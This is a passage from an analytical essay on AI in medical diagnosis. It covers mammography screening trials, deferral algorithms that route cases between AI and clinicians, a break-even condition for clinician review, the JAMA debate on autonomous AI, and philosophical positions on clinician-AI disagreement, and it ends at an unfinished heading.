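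Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and a scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. This left the AI group with too many easy scans. The "normal" tag was visible in the list of scans waiting to be read, and some radiologists read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer lacked useful features, such as zooming in on all four images together.

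To correct for this, the researchers changed their analysis plan to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer, given the readers and whether the scan had the tag. After this correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

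The correction changed the recall result from 16% more recalls in the AI group than in the control group to 2.5% fewer. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in simulations and repeated the analysis in several other ways, with similar results. PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a correction can only deal with influences that the researchers knew about and measured. A larger share of the extra cancers was non-invasive than in MASAI. DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that was not statistically significant.

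Eisemann and colleagues also used the PRAIM data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". In the AI group, 154,891 scans had this tag. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with tagged scans and found 20 cancers among them. Had nobody read these scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, recalls would have been 15% lower, and more than half of the readings would have been unnecessary. But follow-up for the last women screened was only about 200 days, so the study could not count the tagged women who developed interval cancers later.

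### Deferral as an algorithm

In MASAI, the score measured how likely a woman was to have cancer. Deferral instead depends on whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right about each case. A scan can be very likely to show cancer and still not need a clinician if the AI is reliable on such scans.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes a deferral system called CoDoC. It needs past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. Few past cases will have any particular score, especially among patients with the disease, so CoDoC fits smooth curves to the data instead of using raw counts. For a new patient, it uses whichever decision, the AI's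 or the clinicians', has the better record at that patient's score, allowing for the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

The table shows the idea with invented figures for 10,000 women in each of three score ranges. One missed cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms.

| AI score | Women with cancer | AI's errors | Clinicians' errors | Weighted errors (AI, clinicians) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
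| Low (AI clears everyone) | 5 | 5 misses | 1 miss, 500 false alarms | 500, 600 | AI |
| Middle (AI flags everyone) | 200 | 9,800 false alarms | 40 misses, 490 false alarms | 9,800, 4,490 | Clinicians |
| High (AI flags everyone) | 7,000 | 3,000 false alarms | 700 misses, 600 false alarms | 3,000, 70,600 | AI |

The result depends on how many false alarms a miss counts as. If a miss counted as 200, the clinicians would also decide the low-scoring cases, because the AI's five misses would count as 1,000 false alarms, more than the clinicians' 500.

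Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. When it passed cases to the usual double reading, they reported 25% fewer false alarms than double reading for everyone, about the same number of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. Judging by the specificities, 96.9% with CoDoC and 96.1% without it, false alarms seem to have fallen by about a fifth. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial AI systems. They showed that no deferral rule based on the AI score could have helped much with the other two.

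CoDoC needs only the AI's score, so a hospital can add it to a commercial system without altering that system. But it treats all scans with the same score alike, even if one shows a faint lump and another only a smudge. The test relied on past decisions by clinicians who had no AI, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself called the medical setting hypothetical. CoDoC would let AI recall or clear many women without a human reader, which neither MASAI nor PRAIM did.

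### Routing cases among several clinicians

CoDoC treats clinicians as a single alternative to the AI, but a hospital has clinicians with different skills and limited time. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define the wider problem as assigning each case to the best expert, given both accuracy and cost. They developed objectives for training AI systems to make these assignments, and proved mathematical guarantees for those objectives.

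To see why limited time matters, suppose a specialist can read only one of three scans and a general radiologist will read the other two.

| Scan | General radiologist's chance of error | Specialist's chance of error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| B | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The specialist is more accurate on all three scans, so a rule based on accuracy alone would send her all of them. If she has time for only one, she should take C, even though it is the scan she is most likely to get wrong.

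Learning such a rule for real clinicians requires data on each of them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that the usual methods need every expert's answer to every training case, which would be very expensive with radiologists, and proposes ways to ask only some of them. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses the tendency to send most cases to a few experts, which in a hospital could exhaust the best readers and leave the others without practice. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) deals with tired readers, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

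### Wrong scores and relaxed readers

All these methods depend on the score meaning the same thing at a new site as it did where the developers tested it. A well-calibrated score matches how often patients who receive it have the disease. In MASAI, the developers had set up the AI to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of scans, but it gave that score to only 7.2%, so fewer women than planned had two readers. In London, Google's system at first flagged far more women than the researchers intended.

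A service can spot an unexpected number of high scores within weeks, but it is much harder to tell whether more cancers are getting low scores. If the risk in MASAI's lowest group were four times as high at another site, a first reader would find one cancer per 1,250 readings instead of one per 5,000, and those scans would need a reader even with the limit of 2,300 readings per cancer. A service that had stopped reading them might not find out until interval cancers appeared. It could check a random sample, but readers would find only about two cancers in 10,000 of these scans at the original risk and about four at double the risk, a difference that could easily be chance. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a debate in which the radiologist Warren Gefter said that autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous detection of such changes in real time, and that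 no methods for this exist yet.

Even a well-calibrated score will be too low for some women with cancer, and those women get the fewest readers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a score of 10 captured 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. The other 55% would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. Many were probably invisible on the mammogram, so a second reader would not have helped, but some of the visible ones may have needed a second reader.

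Readers may also pay less attention when they know a scan is low-risk. MASAI's designers wanted some of this effect. They expected radiologists who knew the score to recall women with low-risk scans less readily, which would reduce false alarms, and those with high-risk scans more readily, which would reduce misses. The radiologists did not simply follow the score. Among the first 490 scans in the extra-high-risk group, they recalled 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. However, Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI.

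In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. This doesn't prove that the tag made them hurry, because normal scans are quicker to read anyway and the study could not measure reading times without the AI viewer. The cancers they found are more informative. Among scans that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group (20 cancers) and 0.23 in the control group (25 cancers). This is only weak evidence that the tag made readers less careful, because the counts are small, the rates are not corrected for the radiologists' choice of viewer, and recalls among these scans were slightly higher in the AI group, which doesn't fit that explanation. If the effect is real, it is small compared with the roughly 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found after a safety-net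 alert.

### Separate roles for AI and clinicians

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, think that radiologists and AI should usually do different parts of the work instead of judging the same image together. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America, describes their proposal. Their argument starts from the disappointing results of AI as an advisor. Rajpurkar says, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

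Rajpurkar and Topol suggest three models for dividing work between radiologists and AI. In the first, AI does the early work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first, and AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. A hospital could combine the models, for example by having AI look at chest X-rays first overnight and doctors go first when they are teaching trainees. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and for a way to certify AI systems for clinical use in addition to regulators' safety checks.

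The first two models avoid the problem of conflicting opinions only if the AI's work doesn't influence the diagnosis. An AI summary of the records that leaves out an earlier cancer could mislead a radiologist as much as a wrong mark on the image. The third model is closest to deferral and shares its weakness, since somebody must decide which cases the AI can handle alone.

The MASAI trial is a problem for the view that roles should be separate. Radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's score on almost every scan and its marks on the most suspicious ones. They found more cancers than radiologists using double reading, with almost the same number of false alarms. They might have done even better without seeing the scores, but the trial did not test that. A new trial could use the AI's scores to decide how many radiologists read each scan in two groups, and show the scores to radiologists in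 only one.

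## When a clinician's review lowers accuracy

In the MASAI trial, radiologists who could overrule the AI found more cancers than double reading did, but the hybrid confirmation tree was less accurate than the AI alone. Letting a clinician overrule an AI can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the AI is and how well the clinician chooses when to overrule it.

### The break-even condition

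Suppose an AI system answers every case and a clinician reviews each answer and may override it. Let a be the AI's accuracy, k the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

accuracy after review = a · (1 − o) + (1 − a) · k

Review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new errors:

(1 − a) · k > a · o, which is the same as k/o > a/(1 − a)

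An AI that is right 85% of the time gives 85 right answers for every 15 errors, so a clinician's review raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than 5.7 times the overturning rate. The correction rate has to be more than 19 times the overturning rate if the AI is right 95% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is right 99% of the time.

The table shows the results of one reviewer checking 1,000 cases with each of two AI systems. The reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 4% of its right answers.

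| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before review | 850 | 950 |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 30 |
| Right answers overturned | 34 | 38 |
| Right answers after review | 906 | 942 |

The reviewer's ratio is 15 in both columns, which is high enough for the first AI but too low for the second. This reviewer stops being useful once the AI's accuracy passes 93.75%.

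These rates are realistic for a good reviewer. If the clinician in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, handled advice as well as Gu's pathologists, they would correct 59% of the AI's errors and overturn 4.4% of its right answers. With the average acceptance rates from the ten datasets, the same clinician would correct 64% of errors but overturn 13% of right answers. The ratio of those two rates is only 4.8, which is why the clinician was right just 83.4% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time.

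A hospital can check the condition without estimating all three numbers. On a yes-or-no question, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, 73% of overrides are right with the first AI and 44% with the second. On an open question, a reviewer who notices a wrong diagnosis can still replace it with another wrong one.

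### The JAMA article

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* It is by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel; the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler; Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic company Curai Health; and Vinod Khosla, who has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor supervise it will probably worsen the results. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

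The argument covers gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. They also accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical work still need people.

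Much of their evidence compares AI with doctors working alone. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges gave Google's AMIE, an AI system for medical interviews, a favourable rating for drawing out the patient's complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

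Results like these show that the AI is more accurate than the doctors, but they don't show that review would do harm, because they don't measure how often a doctor would correct the AI's errors or overturn its right answers. Even with o3's large lead, the break-even ratio at 60% accuracy is only 1.5. A doctor who corrected 15% of its errors would improve accuracy if they overturned fewer than 10% of its right answers.

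The evidence on doctors and AI working together is more relevant. Emanuel and colleagues rely on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which results got worse when people were added to an AI that was more accurate than they were. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The review supports the claim that doctors add little accuracy, but it doesn't show that they lower it.

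They give two reasons why review might get worse over time. The first is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which raises the overturning rate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skill, as endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopy already have, which would lower the correction rate.

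The essay's choice of evidence is open to criticism. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But its most striking clinical example of doctors doing worse than AI alone comes from GPT-4, which is also an old model. Two of its four authors also have money at stake. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes the writer Kent Anderson, who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing". These financial ties are a reason to check the evidence carefully, though they don't affect the break-even arithmetic.

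### Trials of AI alone and doctors with AI

The GPT-4 example is a randomised trial from October 2024. DigitalRosh's *Doctors 74; Doctors+AI* describes its 50 physicians, about half of them still in training. The table lists the physicians' median diagnostic reasoning scores alongside the average scores from the later trial by Everett and colleagues. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports how AI alone scored in that later trial.

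| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

In the 2024 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. But they were given the model as a resource rather than a finished answer to review, so some of the gap may reflect questions they never asked it. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in studies of this kind had never used advanced generative AI before.

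In the later trial, the gap was only 2 points for doctors who used the AI from the start and 5 for those who answered first. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 70 doctors, the trial could easily have missed differences this small. Still, the results suggest that the 16-point gap is not inevitable when a doctor is involved. This trial used a customised AI system, which may have made its answers easier to use, although the cases and scoring also differed.

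Newer reasoning models have raised the accuracy that a reviewer has to improve on. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the notes from 76 real emergency cases. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. This part of the study didn't test doctors using the model, so it can't show whether they would have raised or lowered its accuracy.

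The best evidence from real visits is a study by Zeltzer. Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe it in a reply to their critic Robert Wachter, which Wachter reprints in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They write that an AI system interviewed patients online in 461 visits and recommended treatment, and that the physicians who then saw the patients made worse decisions than the AI, even with access to its recommendations.

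Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists the limitations of what appears to be the same study. The patients contacted a virtual urgent care service with simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. The result therefore supports deferral, with doctors deciding about a fifth of the cases, more than it supports removing doctors altogether. Busy doctors may also not have read the recommendations available to them.

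Radiology may be less of an exception than the *JAMA* essay suggests. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher reports an experiment in which AI alone did better than about three quarters of radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's assessments, their answers moved closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Many of those radiologists would probably have done better by adopting the AI's answer every time.

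### The medical associations' positions

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, oppose autonomous AI care. In June 2026, AMA delegates adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and call for physician oversight whenever it is used in patient care. In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role. The framework gives physicians five lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology, according to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026).

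ACP (2024) said that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making. It published another ethics paper two weeks after the *JAMA* essay. According to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), ACP asks in the new paper that AI support a physician's independent judgment, based on the patient's individual needs and values.

These positions are mainly about the role of doctors. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that performing a diagnostic test is in itself the practice of medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also argues that many of the studies are simulations without blinding and that some don't support the essay's conclusion. The AMA has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the people whose work AI would replace.

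### Incomplete accounts from patients

In most of these tests, the AI received a case that was already written up. Dubois's *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here’s What I Found* summarises an Oxford study that tested AI without that help. About 1,300 people used AI to decide what to do in ten medical scenarios. The AI gave the right advice on how urgently to seek care only about 43% of the time, no better than an ordinary Google search. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the user's first message left out important details.

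Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. One participant reduced "the worst headache of their life" to a bad headache, which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. The objection is fair, but AMIE's results also came from people acting as patients. A more important difference may be that AMIE was built to interview patients, while the Oxford participants had to know what to mention. Dubois had the same problem when he asked ChatGPT about an invented headache. The replies included no questions about his age or how the headache began, and one suggested lying down in a dark room for what could have been a bleed in the brain.

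Complete information does not always solve the problem. Dubois also describes a February 2026 test of ChatGPT Health on 60 full written cases, in which it chose the right level of urgency for 48% of urgent cases and 35% of non-urgent ones. It recommended outpatient follow-up for diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency care. At 48% accuracy, the break-even ratio is about 0.9, so even a mediocre reviewer would help.

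Higher scores may not lead to better health either, whether or not a doctor is involved. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that supported clinicians improved how they documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial did not test AI alone, but most evidence for AI alone consists of similar process measures.

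### Information that the AI lacks

A reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't can correct errors that medical knowledge alone would not reveal. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a Boston intensive care doctor whose patient tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia. The team was about to switch to a narrower antibiotic, but Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same result months earlier and had not improved on treatment for it. He asked an AI tool whether the new result could be a false positive, and its answer was yes, with references. The team kept the broader antibiotics, and later tests supported the decision.

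The AI helped only because Abdulnour knew what to ask, though an AI system with access to the patient's records might have raised the same doubt, since the earlier test was presumably in them. Instincts like those of Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant who writes for the Advisory Board, would be harder to automate. More than once in a neurological intensive care unit, she acted on a feeling that something was wrong although the scans and scores showed no change, and she believes that this altered the outcome. To find out whether such instincts improve accuracy, researchers would also have to count the times they were wrong, which people remember less well.

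Clinicians may also stop using what they know about the patient once they see the AI's answer. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, this relationship reversed. A hospital that keeps a reviewer for their knowledge of the patient may therefore need to have them record a judgement based on that knowledge before they see the AI's answer.

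### Unusual cases

An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be much less accurate on unusual patients. Medical Economics reports that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are unusual and the AI gets half of them wrong. As before, the reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 4% of its right answers.

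| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| AI's errors | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Right answers overturned | 37 | 1 | 38 |
| Net effect of review | −22 | +14 | −8 |

If a clinician reviews every case, the number of correct answers falls from 950 to 942, but if the clinician reviews only the unusual cases, it rises to 964. The average across all cases can therefore make review look useless even when it would help some patients a lot.

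However, somebody has to recognise which cases are unusual, and an AI can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a patient is unlike any in its training data. The reviewer may also do worse on these cases than the table assumes, since cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Review can reduce harm by removing the worst errors, even if the total number of errors stays the same or rises slightly. With the 95% AI in the first table, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and introduces 38. Review would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were, on average, more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the new ones.

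Review can also make up for other safeguards a hospital lacks. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Nicholson Price that hospitals without the staff to test AI systems rely on clinicians as the last defence against errors. But those hospitals are the least likely to know how often their clinicians' overrides are right. If a hospital needs review only to monitor the AI, it could have clinicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, and let the AI's answers stand in the rest.

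Patients may want a doctor involved regardless of the effect on accuracy. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a survey in which about 3,000 American adults each evaluated 12 imaginary medical visits. They strongly preferred AI that performed at least as well as specialists, but they were also more likely to choose a visit that involved a clinician.

Wachter makes a related argument by comparing doctors to doormen. Automatic doors did not make doormen redundant, because doormen also take in parcels and listen to residents. Likewise, even when AI is better at diagnosis, doctors still break bad news and help patients choose. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody, whereas doctors make fatal mistakes. These arguments are partly about different questions, since Wachter's supports having a doctor present and the reply is an objection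 to letting the doctor overrule the AI. A doctor could explain a diagnosis and help the patient choose a treatment without the power to change the diagnosis, although many doctors would find that hard to accept, especially if they remained legally responsible.

### What AI has done without a clinician

Most claims about AI working alone come from tests in which it affected nobody's care.

| Task | Evidence | Did AI act without a clinician for each decision? |
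|---|---|---|
| Adjusting insulin doses in type 2 diabetes | Randomised trial, 2023 | Apparently yes |
| Prescribing | Pilot in Utah | Yes |
| Recommending treatment in virtual urgent care | 461 real visits | No, physicians decided |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | Notes from 76 real cases | No, on paper only |
| Interviewing patients | 159 simulated consultations | No real patients |
| Clearing low-risk mammograms | Calculations from PRAIM | No, radiologists read every scan |

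In the insulin trial, which Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary physician care. Adjusting insulin doses is unusually suitable for automation because patients can measure their blood sugar at home and a poor dose soon shows up in the readings. A wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months, so the trial provides little evidence on whether AI could safely diagnose alone.

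Utah has permitted autonomous AI prescribing in a pilot (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*), but that doesn't show it is safe. Whyte publicly objected that patients need to know such systems have had rigorous evaluation and meaningful oversight. Emanuel and colleagues point out that current liability and payment rules make it hard to test AI alone in working clinics, so the shortage of such trials doesn't show that AI would do badly in them. Where regulators allow it, a trial could randomly assign patients to AI decisions that a doctor can or cannot override, record every override, and compare patients' outcomes.

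## Whether a disagreement with AI requires another clinician

A hospital can use the break-even condition to decide whether its clinicians should be able to override an AI system. But when an AI contradicts a physician's diagnosis, the physician has to decide about one patient, usually without knowing why the AI gave its answer. Philosophers have defended three responses: asking another physician, deferring to the AI, and overruling it.

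### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue for asking another physician. Under their rule of disagreement, a physician whose diagnosis an AI contradicts must get a second opinion from another physician, while one whose diagnosis the AI confirms may go ahead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A physician who gives a second opinion owes the case as much care as the first physician and has comparable training, so the two opinions deserve equal weight. If they conflict, the first physician should become less confident.
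2. The physician in charge is responsible for the final diagnosis and may not dismiss a colleague's opinion without justification.
3. Two physicians can look for that justification by exchanging reasons. One may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need more evidence. They also share responsibility for the result.
4. An AI can neither give reasons nor respond to them, and nobody can hold it responsible. A physician who disagrees with it can pick a side but can't resolve the disagreement.
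5. The AI's dissent should therefore bring in another physician. If the AI agrees, there is nothing to resolve, and its answer counts as confirming evidence.

LIME, a method for explaining an AI's output, estimates which features of a case influenced that output most. Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician still has to interpret those features, and will do so using the same assumptions that the second opinion should be checking.

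The claim that an AI can't exchange reasons fitted the diagnostic systems of 2021 better than today's language models, which can defend a diagnosis and respond to objections, though not reliably. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, some models gave in to bad arguments and others resisted good ones. If models get better at this, the argument will depend mainly on responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* defends that part, arguing that AI lacks the consciousness and capacity for moral choice that responsibility requires.

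Kempt and Nagel illustrate the point about responsibility with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies before they can discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel think we would not let the physician simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. But if nobody else were available, the physician could re-examine the patient, come to agree with the colleague and take sole responsibility for the diagnosis. The analogy is a good argument for getting another opinion where possible, but it doesn't show that changing one's diagnosis without one is irresponsible.

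It is also unclear what should happen when the second physician sides with the AI. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about the article, Kempt and Nagel write that another human opinion may be needed to break the tie, which would make their rule much the same as the hybrid confirmation tree. In the article, however, the physician in charge still makes the final diagnosis, so a stubborn one could keep rejecting correct answers. The tree's measured accuracy applies only to the version of their rule with a tiebreak.

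Whether the rule saves work depends on what a hospital did before. In the earlier example, a physician who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time disagree in 290 of 1,000 cases. German breast screening, one of Kempt and Nagel's examples, already requires a second opinion on every mammogram, so at these rates the rule would save 710 second opinions per 1,000 cases. In a clinic where one physician normally decides alone, it would add 290. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think getting a diagnosis matters more than being able to assign responsibility for it.

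### Agreement and shared errors

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. Two judges can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and nobody can tell whether their answers support each other without knowing the reasons. Physicians judge a colleague's expertise partly by hearing the colleague's reasons. They can't do this with an opaque AI, whether or not it agrees.

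If the woman with the faint specks on her mammogram has cancer but radiologist A and the AI both clear her, then under the rule of disagreement nobody asks radiologist B, who would have recalled her. Yet A may have reason to give the AI's agreement little weight, such as knowing that the AI often misses such specks or that it learned from the labels of radiologists who read them as A does. Kempt and Nagel therefore go too far when they write that without a disagreement, the physician "has no reason to assume they could be mistaken".

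Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement with AI requires a second physician, agreement does too. Since this would cancel the time AI saves, they see it as a possible reason to reject the requirement altogether.

However, a second opinion is much less useful when the physician and the AI agree than when they disagree. In the example above, they agree in 710 cases and are both wrong in 30 of them. Suppose a second physician, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, judged all 710. This physician would dissent in 24 of the 30 wrong cases, but also in 136 of the 680 right ones. Only 15% of these dissents would be correct, and the first physician would have to work out which ones. If the decision were made by majority vote, the second physician's judgements would change nothing in these 710 cases, because the first physician and the AI would always outvote the second physician.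 In the disputed cases, the second physician casts the deciding vote and is right 80% of the time.

This defence of the rule is weaker when the first physician and the AI share more errors. If they are both wrong in 70 cases instead of 30, 28% of the second physician's dissents are correct. A hospital could estimate how often they share errors by having second physicians judge a random sample of cases on which the first physician and the AI agree. Jongsma and Sand also suggest training physicians to watch for a decline in the AI's accuracy and for poor data. This could reveal a pattern of shared errors that no single case would show.

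### Second opinions without an exchange of reasons

Many second opinions involve no exchange of reasons. In double reading, two readers who agree don't have to give their reasons, and some services settle disagreements without discussion. In the case that A and the AI both got wrong, B could have sent the mammogram to arbitration by answering "recall", without explaining why.

In such a case, an independent judgement catches the error, and an AI can provide one too. Its inability to argue therefore matters less than Kempt and Nagel suppose, at least for images. Giving reasons matters more when one physician can point to something the other has overlooked, such as the subtle fractures in the study by Duggan and colleagues.

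Equal weight is also doubtful when the second opinion comes from an AI. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, some experienced clinicians consulted AI when they were still unsure after examining a lesion. They compared this to asking a colleague, but differed on whether that colleague was more expert than they were, equally expert or less expert. Equal weight would be appropriate only if the AI were equally expert, which depends on its measured accuracy.

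### Deferring to the AI

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses two arguments for deferring to the AI. Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an AI that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. They think it would seem reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because developers probably trained and tested the AI on the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch (2021) go further, arguing that when an AI is superior, a practitioner who takes the duty to form accurate beliefs seriously will adopt its verdict.

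An AI trained on several experts' labels may have learned the errors they share, so its training is a weaker reason to defer to it than it seems. Its accuracy in disputes is a better reason. In the example above, the AI is right in 170 of the 290 disputes, or 59%. If it were right 95% of the time overall, it would be right in 83% of disputes. A physician who knew only these rates would do best to defer every time.

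Physicians usually know more than that. Pozzi and colleagues mention the patient's account of the illness and the instinct that comes with experience. They also think claims of AI's superiority are often inflated. Bjerring and Busch accept that such knowledge sometimes excuses a physician for departing from the AI's advice, but they put the burden of proof on the physician. Pozzi and colleagues object that this makes clinical judgement subordinate from the start. But the burden seems fair if the AI is more accurate, because people in Berger's ten datasets rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their own judgement.

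Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that deferring to AI may give the physician a more accurate belief but can lead to a decision that neglects what the patient wants.

### Overruling the AI

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, give the best argument for letting the physician overrule the AI. They argue that because only the physician can take responsibility for the decision, the physician must be able to settle a disagreement with the AI, even at the risk of deciding wrongly. They call this a "prerogative to be wrong". A physician who feared blame every time they disagreed with the AI might stop proposing rare diagnoses, or look at the AI's answer first and agree with it.

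The physician may settle the dispute alone but must still give reasons for rejecting the AI's answer. Rejecting it without adequate reasons would be as bad as ignoring a colleague's second opinion. This position is more permissive than the rule of disagreement, although Kempt and Nagel worked on both articles.

Kempt and colleagues also separate disagreements from simple errors. In one of their examples, a physician writes down the wrong treatment history and the AI has the right one. In another, the AI misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who feels well. In both cases, the solution is to find and correct the error. A real disagreement remains only if both answers are reasonable. For example, an AI may report an early cancer when the physician sees none but can understand how the AI reached its result. Checking the file and the images before calling a colleague would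 make some second opinions unnecessary.

Guidelines often say that clinicians must be able to overrule AI, but not when they should. Pozzi and colleagues worry that clinicians will reject good advice because they dislike algorithms. They cite an example from outside medicine, in which five people were seriously injured on the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers after someone overrode a computerised safety system. They add that harm from overruling a correct medical AI seems to be under-researched.

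A physician with the right to overrule the AI could still defer to it in every disagreement, because the right determines who makes the decision, while deference concerns which answer the physician should accept. Neither approach helps when the physician and the AI make the same error, because they then have no disagreement to resolve.

### The pulmonary embolism case

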